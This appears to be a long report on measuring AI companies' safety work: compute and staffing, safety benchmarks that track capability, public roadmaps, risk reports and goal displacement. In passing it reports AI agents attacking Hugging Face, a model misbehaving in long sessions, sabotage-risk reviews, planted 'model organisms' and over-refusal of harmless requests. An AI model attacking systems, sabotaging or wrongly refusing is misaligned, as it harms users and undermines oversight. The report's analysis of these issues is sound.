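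A multi-year grant suits research that takes a long time to produce results, because the team can hire people and start experiments without justifying them again every quarter. If the grant is for compute, the company would probably have to reserve specific processors that other teams can't book. Otherwise the safety team would still have to wait in the queue.

Board approval of a safety team's compute budget works best if directors also see how much compute the team actually uses. Most boards would look at a budget once a year, but OpenAI's leadership could change a team's compute every quarter and refuse extra requests in between. A director who saw only the yearly plan would have missed most of what happened to the Superalignment team. A quarterly list of requests and refusals would be short and fairly easy to produce.

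One advantage of outside money is that a chief executive who dislikes the findings can't cut it. The largest promise of this kind comes from the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the Foundation had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". On March 24, 2026, the Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of that within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to the Foundation to lead the resilience work, which includes supporting independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research.

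These are very large sums for a field this small, but here too, pledging money is different from using it. The $25 billion has no stated deadline, and OpenAI's answer does not divide it between curing diseases and making AI safer. The $1 billion does have a deadline, so by the end of March 2027 outsiders should be able to compare it with the grants the Foundation has made.

The money is also less independent than a grant from a funder with no ties to OpenAI. The Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, so its wealth depends on the success of the company whose risks it wants to reduce. OpenAI describes the money as support for the wider safety field. It would not protect the budget of a team inside OpenAI, whereas the separate fund Caputo proposes would. An outside tester with a Foundation grant could afford good staff but might still have to ask OpenAI for access to the next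 model.

### Counting safety staff

Companies rarely publish how much compute their safety teams use, so outsiders tend to count people. When the main developers declined to give the technology columnist Parmy Olson their staff numbers, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate them. Olson (2026) published the estimate in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*

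Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4%. Anthropic had 119 of them. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people who worked on alignment, on security or on protecting users' mental health.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included safety fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders paid for reporting flaws through bug bounties, which would raise the number. It would also have missed employees who say little about their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none offered a better one.

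*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that estimates how many people work in the field, gives much smaller numbers for the same companies, with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It puts the worldwide total at about 600 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

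The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published research, then made what the author called an intuitive guess. Readers objected that some of the guesses were too low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the true current total might be 50% to 100% higher. The author attributed the revisions partly to a new method, which assigns each organisation its present size for every year since it was founded, but accepted that the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind could be too low.

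The staff numbers for OpenAI differ the most. The forum post gives 15 technical researchers and 10 people in governance, while Zico Kolter put the number at about 200. Kolter counted many more kinds of work, and his figure may describe a later date. OpenAI probably hired in between, but his broader definition could easily explain most of the difference.

A hypothetical company has 4,000 employees, of whom 80 do safety research, so a critic can say that 2% of its staff work on safety. The company replies that it also has 120 people building safeguards and 200 in policy and content moderation, which brings the total to 400, or 10%. Both percentages are accurate and describe the same workforce, but they count different jobs as safety work.

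The choice of total matters just as much. If 800 of the 4,000 employees are researchers, the 80 safety researchers make up 2% of employees but 10% of researchers. If the company then doubled its sales force, safety researchers would become a smaller share of employees, even though the company's research priorities had not changed.

A fair comparison between companies would need a shared definition of safety staff. The Future of Life Institute proposed a reasonable one in its 2026 survey, which asked for the number of full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers on each technical safety team, with each person counted only once, under their main team. Only Z.ai gave a number. Competitors could learn something from a staff list broken down by project, but they would probably gain little from a single total.

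### What headcounts leave out

Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". It said the estimate of 119 "materially understates" how many of its people spend their working day reducing risks from advanced AI. This could well be true. If 500 engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would do the work of 50 full-time staff, but Glass.ai would probably count none of them. The company could test the claim by asking people how they spent the past month, but it has not published any such survey.

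OpenAI's account of its defences, published in November 2026, lists sandboxes for models under development, alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that can block a model's actions. Some of the people who build these are presumably ordinary infrastructure engineers. OpenAI would have good reason to count their work as safety work, although few of them would have "safety" in their job titles.

Some of the largest safety costs come from delays to training. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it made its research systems more secure and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. A delay like this never appears in a safety team's budget, but it could cost the company more than the team's salaries for the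 year.

That cost doesn't directly measure how much OpenAI cares about safety. The pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and two employees had warned executives months earlier that monitoring was inadequate. A company that had paid for better monitoring in the spring might have had less to repair in August, so it could have spent less on safety in total and had a better record.

Companies can also spend more on safety for reasons that have little to do with danger. Talented researchers often want to work for a company that takes safety seriously, and Fortune (2024) reported that safety was helping AI companies attract them. The recruitment benefit can therefore justify the cost of a new safety team or a large pledge, even if the resulting research never affects a model.

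Better methods can reduce a company's spending on safety. If OpenAI's researchers found a detector that caught the same misbehaviour with a quarter of the compute, the monitoring overhead would drop from 20% to 5%. An outsider who saw only the spending might think the company had lost interest in safety.

Olson argues that spending is the real measure of a company's commitment, and mentions that one person was the main author of the 84-page set of principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. But Olson points out that about a dozen people, in a workforce of roughly 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. Olson complains that such projects get more attention than their size deserves, but they are also a good reason not to dismiss a team for being small.

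Refused requests for computing power are better evidence of a company's priorities than its total safety budget or headcount, provided the requests were sensible. Nobody can show that 119 people are enough to make Anthropic's models safe, or that 238 would be, but when a company refuses a team the processors for a planned experiment, that experiment does not happen. However, any research team would like more compute than it has, and some of Superalignment's ideas might have failed even with unlimited processors.

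Headcounts may also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. OpenAI now lists "Automating Alignment", the aim of Superalignment's original plan, among its safety projects. Ten researchers who direct thousands of AI agents could do more than a department of 200, if the company lets them run the agents. The Future of Life Institute's question about safety teams covered the number of people on them but not how much compute they had.

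## How the work of a safety team is measured

Even a safety team with enough staff and computing power may struggle to show what it has achieved. When its work succeeds, a harm does not happen, and the worst harms are too rare for a count of them to show how well the team is doing.

Suppose a team halves the yearly chance of a disaster at its company, from 2% to 1%. Its work raises the chance of a year without a disaster from 98% to 99%, and the chance of ten such years in a row from about 82% to 90%. An executive who sees ten years without a disaster therefore can't tell whether the team prevented one. A disaster wouldn't show whether the team was effective either, because even a very good team leaves some risk.

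Companies therefore rely on substitutes, which are things they can count and which ought to rise or fall with the danger.

### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

| Kind of measure | Examples | What it captures | How to improve the number without improving safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: what the company provides | Staff, money, computing power | How much the team could do | Relabel existing engineers as safety staff |
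| Activities: what the team does | Tests run, time spent on reviews, share of launches reviewed | Whether the team did the work it promised | Run many easy or nearly identical tests |
| Outputs: what the work produces, or how a model behaves in tests | Safeguard failure rate, wrongful refusals, flaws found | The state of a model or filter under test conditions | Choose weaker attacks, or report one flaw as three |
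| Outcomes: what happens in real use | Incidents, time to detect a problem, time to fix it | Harm and near misses that someone noticed | Narrow the definition of an incident, or look less hard |

A safety team's activities are easy to count, but the total is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview would have rated well on this measure because it included about a dozen tests, but it missed the behaviour behind the later incidents. Review time is also hard to interpret, because a three-week review may have been thorough or may have included two weeks of waiting for access to the model.

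The safeguard failure rate is the share of dangerous requests that get past a filter. If 20 of 1,000 test requests get through, the rate is 2%. If the testers add another 1,000 crude requests that the filter always catches, the rate falls to 1%, although the filter is the same. The team could also lower the rate by making the filter so strict that it blocks a nurse's question about overdoses. That would raise the rate of wrongful refusals, the share of harmless requests that a model turns away, so a company needs to look at both rates.

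Incident counts depend on how hard the company looks for problems. If it installs better monitoring in March, it may record three times as many incidents in April even if the danger is falling. Time to fix can also be misleading. A team that fixes nine small flaws in a day each but leaves a serious one open for six months has a median time to fix of one day.

The point at which timing starts also matters. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to a commentary by rud.is (2026). Timing only from the company's discovery of the gap would have left out most of the period when customers were using a less protected model.

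Real failures are rare, but researchers can partly make up for this by planting faults and measuring how many of them auditors find. Anthropic has tested its alignment arguments on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. If colleagues hide faults in 20 models and auditors find 17, the auditors' catch rate is 85%. That rate is a good guide to how many real faults they would catch only if the planted faults resemble real ones, and nobody knows what the real ones will look like.

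### What practitioners have reported

Interviews with staff give some idea of which measures companies used in practice. However, the two best-known studies predate most of today's safety frameworks, and they cover responsible-AI staff rather than frontier safety teams.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. They recruited the interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and 21 were in the United States. Most said that no metric captured the true effect of their work. Those in product teams often had to express it in clicks, new users or lost customers, and the most common measure was whether they had delivered work that brought in revenue. Some considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than having none.

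Some have tried to make a financial case for safety teams, arguing that it is much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than afterwards. The argument is sensible, but when a team fixes a problem early, nobody sees what the company would otherwise have spent.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning without an ethics role. They also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. They found three main obstacles: pressure to launch, demands for numbers, and frequent reorganisations.

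Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff but had deadlines to meet. One interviewee recalled the typical reply as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch metrics.

The demand for numbers was sometimes impossible to meet. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to look for proof that slowing the product down would cost less than letting harm continue. He never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept doing what increased engagement. In effect, the burden of proof fell on the ethics staff rather than the product team. Other engineers were willing to use fairness tools but wanted to know the pass mark, perhaps 80% or 85%, and often there wasn't one.

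The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisations like this also make progress harder to measure, because comparing results over time requires someone who remembers how the team took the first measurement.

Both studies probably overrepresent people with complaints, and many of those who declined to take part in the second cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Frontier safety teams have since gained some of the pass marks that the engineers wanted, such as the 80% alarm threshold on OpenAI's test of laboratory knowledge, but a pass mark helps only if the company wants the test to be hard.

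For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China about red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. Five were university researchers, and more than half of the 17 had been doing the work for less than a year. Many reported that testing began only after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders (the "blue team") win to avoid trouble later. Another said leaders ordered his team to stop after it found a way into the systems behind a weather-prediction product. A company could report either exercise as a successful defence.

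Other teams checked AI systems' output against lists of words. At a social media platform, four people each watched for their own set of keywords in an AI system's comments. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce them. A system can pass such a test and still give harmful advice in words that are not on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, so it aimed to be the second least compliant.

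These accounts come from a small, young sample, and some of the products were shopping or fashion apps, so they are weak evidence about how OpenAI or Google DeepMind runs its tests. They still provide good evidence that the number of attacks repelled means little unless the attackers were allowed to succeed.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks that produces a score. Benchmarks are appealing as a measure of a safety team's output because anyone can run them on any model and compare the results. In 2024 a group led by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, asked whether safety benchmarks measure safety or mostly how capable a model is. If they measure capability, a company can present work that does little to reduce danger as safety progress, a practice called safetywashing.

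In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled scores, each multiplied by the weight for that test. This number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' test scores.

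They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, after adjusting every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are the same, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

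| What the benchmark should measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability for supervising very capable models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
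| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity part | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with general capability. If a company judges its safety team on TruthfulQA and then trains a larger model, the score will probably rise even if the safety team did nothing. The team will then get credit for the work of the people who built the model. A team judged on WMDP would have the opposite problem. More capable models would know more about dangerous biology, so the safety score would fall even if the team did good work.

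An obvious remedy is to measure the same model with and without the team's method. Ren and colleagues accept that this works in principle but doubt that such rules last once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a check on the ambiguous questions that test for bias. The questions with clear answers had a capability correlation of 76.8%, but Google DeepMind still reported the results on them as a safety result.

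Some researchers prefer safety measures that control for a model's general capability by design. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and its ranking of language models had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The root mean squared calibration error, which isolates the mismatch between confidence and correctness, had only a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. Two teams using these different measures could therefore report on "calibration" for the same models and reach different conclusions about who had made progress.

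A property can still matter when the correlation is high. If bigger models repeat fewer falsehoods, users benefit whether or not the safety team caused the improvement. But a high correlation suggests that the company could move its safety researchers to problems that will not shrink as models grow. A benchmark with a low correlation may still be useless, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

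### What later studies added

The 2024 study used very old models, but newer work supports its main point. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They found the same patterns in models released before and after October 2024. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with rankings on other tests of the same safety concept. The accuracy score on BBQ, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, tracked reasoning more closely than bias.

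Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two benchmarks were more likely to rank models alike if both used an AI judge than if both were meant to measure the same thing. A team could therefore improve its ranking by switching to a benchmark with a more favourable format. They caution that "safety" may have many parts, in which case disagreement between benchmarks would not indicate a bad test.

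Refusal is the clearest exception to the link with capability, and it raises the problem of the nurse again. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found a similar result with 134 models. It reduced eight safety benchmarks to three underlying abilities. One was strictness about refusing, with three tests of refusal at one end and a test of excessive refusal at the other. A team that reports only tests of refusal can raise its score by making the model stricter with everyone.

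A model can sometimes outscore others on a safety benchmark without reading the questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

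Among the models tested, Llama-3.1-8B scored best on the AgentHarm benchmark, although this small model recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless. An agent gets a high safety score on AgentHarm if it completes little of a harmful task, whether it refused or tried and failed, so a high score can reflect a lack of skill.

Wang and colleagues' work also shows that correlations in studies of this kind can disappear when more models are tested. They found a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The 2024 study's strongest correlations are probably too large to disappear this way, but with only 26 models, its weaker ones are less reliable.

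Averaging several benchmarks does not solve these problems. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five benchmarks into a single mean. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) points out that people commonly read this mean as a measure of a model's safety. The Future of Life Institute uses HELM Safety as one of the indicators in its company grades. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, found that 68% of the benchmarks it examined tested only a single exchange with a model, unlike the long sessions in which Mythos Preview misbehaved. The review also warns that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve the harm users experience, because nobody has checked the scale against real harm.

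### Public goals with dates

A company can also announce what its safety staff will do and by when, so that outsiders can check. Anthropic does this in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, first set in February 2026. GovAI describes the goals as non-binding, but Anthropic hopes they will act as a "forcing function" on departments that do not share a manager. It gives the unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

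Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of the old wordings, makes it possible to compare promises with results.

| Goal | Original target | Result by October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | Met on March 29; Anthropic then chose not to set a follow-up goal |
| Start ambitious security research projects | April 1, 2026 | Met, with two projects |
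| List what extreme security would require and cost | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Met |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Met, in Anthropic's view, by its Advanced AI Framework |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, the principles its models should follow | October 1, 2026 | Partly unmet, then retired |
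| Find jailbreaks better than outside participants do | January 1, 2027 | Met early, on October 6 |

Some of these goals were easy to meet because they describe activities, such as completing a report or choosing two projects, that a company can do without making any model safer. The jailbreak goal was more demanding because it measured Anthropic's results against other people's. Anthropic pays outsiders a bounty for getting past its biological-weapons filters, and it wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. It tried an automated system on eight bounty questions against three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other, in a day or two instead of weeks or months.

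This is a strong result on a clear test, although Anthropic wrote the test, ran it and judged the outcome. The test also measures only how well the company finds weaknesses. To know whether customers are safer, outsiders would need to see how many of those weaknesses the company then fixed, and how quickly.

The constitution goal went less well. Anthropic kept the public document up to date and made interpretability part of its assessments, but it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing this routinely. Stopping may have been sensible, but the result could mean either that the check was unnecessary or that it failed to detect conflicts. The company could have found out which by adding a few examples to the sample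 that it knew conflicted with the constitution.

Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. It said it delayed the extreme-security project to put the staff on more urgent security work, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it. The archive at least prevents the company from quietly replacing an old date with a new one. Anthropic's next deadlines are December 15, 2026, for a policy proposal, and January 1, 2027, for two systems, one to investigate attacks automatically and one to monitor internal AI development.

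### Risk Reports as a measure

Roadmap goals track what the staff deliver, while Anthropic's Risk Reports estimate how much danger remains, which is closer to what people want to know. The first report under version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, rated several categories of catastrophic risk.

The ratings are words such as "very low" and "low", without published probabilities that could later be checked against events. Outsiders can still check the reasoning. With access to some non-public material, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on models that automate research. In its original review, METR said that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. This criticism of the argument does not mean that the risk was high. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a separate report on the risk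 of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, described the evidence as generally clear but asked for more analysis in places.

In the August report, two of the four risk ratings got worse, though neither rose above "low", according to rud.is. Anthropic left its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Hacking changed the report more than any other subject and worried the company most, but it had no rating of its own, so a reader who compared only the four ratings would have missed it.

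A worse rating does not necessarily mean that the safety team has failed. The model may have become more capable, or the team may have discovered an existing problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes being sceptical of these reports at first but coming to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it did not have to. Paying safety staff according to the rating would give them a reason to leave such facts out.

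### How companies appraise individuals

Very little is public about how the main AI companies appraise individual safety staff or decide their bonuses. Outsiders cannot tell whether a tester at OpenAI or Anthropic gains more from a published paper, a blocked launch or a launch that went ahead on time. This makes it hard for them to check whether AI companies follow the banking rule that risk staff's pay should not depend on the results of the business they oversee.

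The closest evidence comes from the older interviews. Rakova and colleagues were told that performance reviews did not account for responsible-AI work, which made recognition for it difficult or impossible to get. Eleven of the 26 interviewees did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and one interviewee said that many volunteers struggled to fit it into their reviews. Ali and colleagues concluded that companies were likely to promote people for improving the main business metrics and meeting launch dates. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to report a problem near launch, with no protection if he did.

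Frontier safety staff have at least one advantage, because safety is their official job, but appraising them fairly is still hard. Two testers might each spend a month on a new model. One finds a serious flaw, and the other finds nothing because the part she tested is sound. A manager who rewards finding flaws would encourage the second tester to exaggerate small ones, while rewarding smooth launches would encourage the first to keep quiet.

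The manager could instead judge the tests by checking whether each tester tried the most dangerous plausible attacks, set the pass mark before seeing the results and found the faults colleagues had planted. This takes much longer than counting flaws, and the manager has to understand the work well enough to recognise a weak test.

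## When serving company strategy displaces safety goals

A manager who can recognise a weak test still has to decide how much good testing should count when judging people who also help with launches. That depends on how far the company expects its safety team to serve the business, which is called strategic alignment. A safeguards team is closely aligned if its filters let the company sell a powerful model to the public. A researcher who studies how to control systems that don't exist yet may produce nothing useful to the business for years.

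Goal displacement happens when a unit starts pursuing whatever earns it rewards instead of its original purpose. Critics worry that aligning a safety team closely with company strategy leads to this. A team that wins its budget by helping with launches may gradually come to see helping as its job, even if the company created it to find reasons for caution.

### What counts as displacement

The sociologist Robert Merton described the process in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An organisation needs reliable staff, so it teaches them to follow its rules strictly. In time the staff treat the rules as absolute, and following them becomes an end in itself. When a case comes up that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, the habits that usually make the organisation efficient cause it to fail.

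Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The authorities ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition.

Merton thought careers encouraged this behaviour, because officials adapt their thoughts and actions to their hopes of promotion. But he warned against blaming it all on self-interest, since people also take pride in how they do their work. Displacement therefore doesn't require bad faith. For example, a tester who joined an AI company to find out whether its models could help terrorists might, three years later, be proudest of delivering every test report on time.

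The term "goal displacement" now covers rewards of any kind, not only devotion to rules, so it is easy to confuse with three other problems. One is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. For example, a team testing a filter that should block questions about biological weapons might choose easy attempts to get past it, so as to get a better score. The testers may still care a great deal about biological weapons, and their goal has been displaced only if they stop asking whether the filter would prevent an attack.

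If an executive orders the safety team to publish only flattering results, management has captured the team. The executive chose that outcome, and a different executive could reverse it, whereas displacement can happen without anyone intending it.

A company can also change its mission openly. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. Outsiders could see the change and object to it. But a mission statement is weak evidence of what safety staff do, since their work could stay the same after the word was removed or shift away from safety while it was still there.

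### Why rewards pull effort away from safety

Economists have a standard explanation of how displacement can start. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a worker with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One example was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure, and argued for a fixed salary instead.

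In the economists' model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The effort benefits the employer but is a burden to the worker. The employer sees only x, a noisy measure of the results, and pays αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the strength of the reward. A higher α makes the worker try harder, but it also makes pay depend more on luck, which the worker dislikes. With a single task, the employer only has to balance effort against risk. With several tasks, α also affects which tasks the worker chooses to do.

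The main results depend on a few assumptions:

- Pay rises in a straight line with measured performance.
- Effort is interchangeable, so an hour costs the worker the same whichever task it goes to.
- The worker will do a certain amount of work without any bonus, and doesn't mind how the employer divides it between the tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom applied this to a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how careful or helpful the contractor is. If the job is worthless when the contractor takes no care, the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed. Even a small bonus would lead the contractor to put all their effort into speed, because an hour spent on care is just as much work and earns nothing. Without the bonus, the contractor is willing to divide their effort as the owner asks. The result holds even if the contractor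 doesn't mind risk.

This may help explain why so many employees get a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties and so had a strong reason to sell more. Managers of very similar restaurants owned by the chain typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees own the long-term value of their restaurants, so they have a reason to protect it, but an employed manager with a large sales bonus might let the restaurant run down. The pattern fits the theory, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

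The advice changes if one task makes the other easier, because a reward for the measured task can then also increase effort on the unmeasured one. At an AI company, for example, a tester who helps to prepare a launch may learn where the product is likely to fail. Rewarding launch support would then do less damage to testing, and might even improve it.

### A team with 100 days

A simpler example shows how strong the pull can be. A safety team has 100 working days to divide between launch support, which gets *a* days, and risk reduction, which gets *b* days. The company gives it this score:

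w√a + (1 − w)m√b

Here w is the weight the company puts on launch support, and m is the share of risk reduction that its measure detects. The square roots mean that each extra day on a task achieves a little less than the one before.

To get the highest score, the team should divide its time so that one more day would add the same amount to either part. That happens when w/(2√a) = (1 − w)m/(2√b), which gives

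a/b = (w/((1 − w)m))²

If the company weights the two tasks equally, w is 0.5 and the best split depends only on m.

| Share of risk reduction detected (m) | Days on launch support | Days on risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 |
| 25% | 94 | 6 |
| 10% | 99 | 1 |

An executive could sincerely say that safety counts for half of the team's score, even though the scoring leads the team to spend only 6 days out of 100 on it. Suppose the two tasks are equally valuable. Moving from an even split of days to 94 and 6 raises the team's score by 17% but reduces the value of its work by 14%, and risk reduction falls by about two-thirds. The executive sees a higher score and has no obvious reason to worry.

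The company could correct for the poor measure by changing the weights. If m is 25%, a weight of 0.2 on launch support brings the team back to an even split. But the company would have to know m, and it can't easily find out how much its measure misses. If m were really 10%, the same weight would leave the team with 86 days of launch support and 14 days of risk reduction.

The example assumes the team cares only about its score, which is unfair to most safety researchers. Many of them chose the job because the dangers worry them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for motives other than pay, noting that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus for it.

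With equal weights and m at 25%, the scoring puts a weight of 0.5 on √a and 0.125 on √b. Now suppose that conscience makes staff care about the risk reduction that the score misses, half as much as they would if it were scored. That adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.1875, to the weight on √b, and the best split becomes 72 days for a and 28 for b. Conscience makes a big difference, but the team still does much less risk reduction than it would with a perfect measure.

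The example also leaves out any benefit one task has for the other, and it treats a year as a single decision. Rewards can change who works on the team. If the people who care most about undetected risks keep getting poor appraisals, some will leave, and their replacements may be happier to spend 94 days on launch support. I would treat the exact numbers as an illustration, because the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

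### Facebook's Responsible AI team

A team at Facebook, now Meta, began with a broad purpose but got most of its support for a narrower one. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes the team's history through interviews with its founder, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, and other current and former employees. Quiñonero later ran OpenAI's Preparedness team.

In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, the company's chief technology officer asked Quiñonero to examine how its algorithms affected society. The team started with five people. One early proposal was to hide comments expressing extreme views unless a reader chose to see them. Members hoped the team could eventually stop AI projects that broke its guidelines. But former employees told Hao it was hard to get money for work that did not help Facebook grow, and the team had few resources.

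At the end of August, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused social media companies of bias against conservatives. About three weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team was created. Bias in AI became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and staff.

The team expanded a tool called Fairness Flow, which lets engineers compare how accurate a model is for different groups of people. Product teams did not have to use it. Facebook still tied pay incentives to growth and engagement (how much people like, share and comment). Hao found that no team at the company had a mandate to make the recommendation systems spread less misinformation.

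Facebook disputed that it had worked on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation. A spokesperson said the company built the team "because it was the right thing to do". The company also said several teams shared the work on misinformation because each knew its own part of the platform. However, its chief technology officer had earlier told Hao that a dedicated team was best practice for important problems that were not yet well defined.

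Hao's account is convincing about the order of events but can't establish why Facebook's leaders acted as they did. Bias was also a real problem. The US housing department accused the company of using characteristics such as race to decide who saw housing advertisements. Bias is also one way algorithms affect society, so Facebook could reasonably describe the change as prioritising part of the team's original purpose.

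Merton described a slow and mostly unintended process, but Facebook's chief executive chose a new priority at a meeting. The case is therefore closer to ordinary management, or to capture if Hao is right about the motive. It still shows that a team's purpose can narrow while its budget grows. The team's headcount also grew, so judging Facebook's commitment by headcount would have missed the change.

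Hao's description of other AI researchers at Facebook shows the effect of rewards more clearly. One former researcher said his team repeatedly found that models designed to maximise engagement made users more polarised. The team proposed showing less of the depressing material to people who seemed at risk of depression, even if they then used Facebook less. A spokesperson could not find any record of this proposal. According to Hao, reviews and salaries depended on completing projects, so employees learned to drop the ones that met resistance and work on those that leaders wanted.

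Facebook's leaders did want a system to predict whether someone was about to commit suicide on a live video. The system hardly affected engagement and required no change to how Facebook ranked posts. The researcher thought the task was nearly impossible and called the project a publicity stunt. Facebook replied that the team later identified users at risk and increased the number of welfare checks, but it did not publish figures on accuracy. The economists would predict something close to this, because managers can easily see whether a project is finished but not how much harm it prevents.

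### OpenAI's "side quests"

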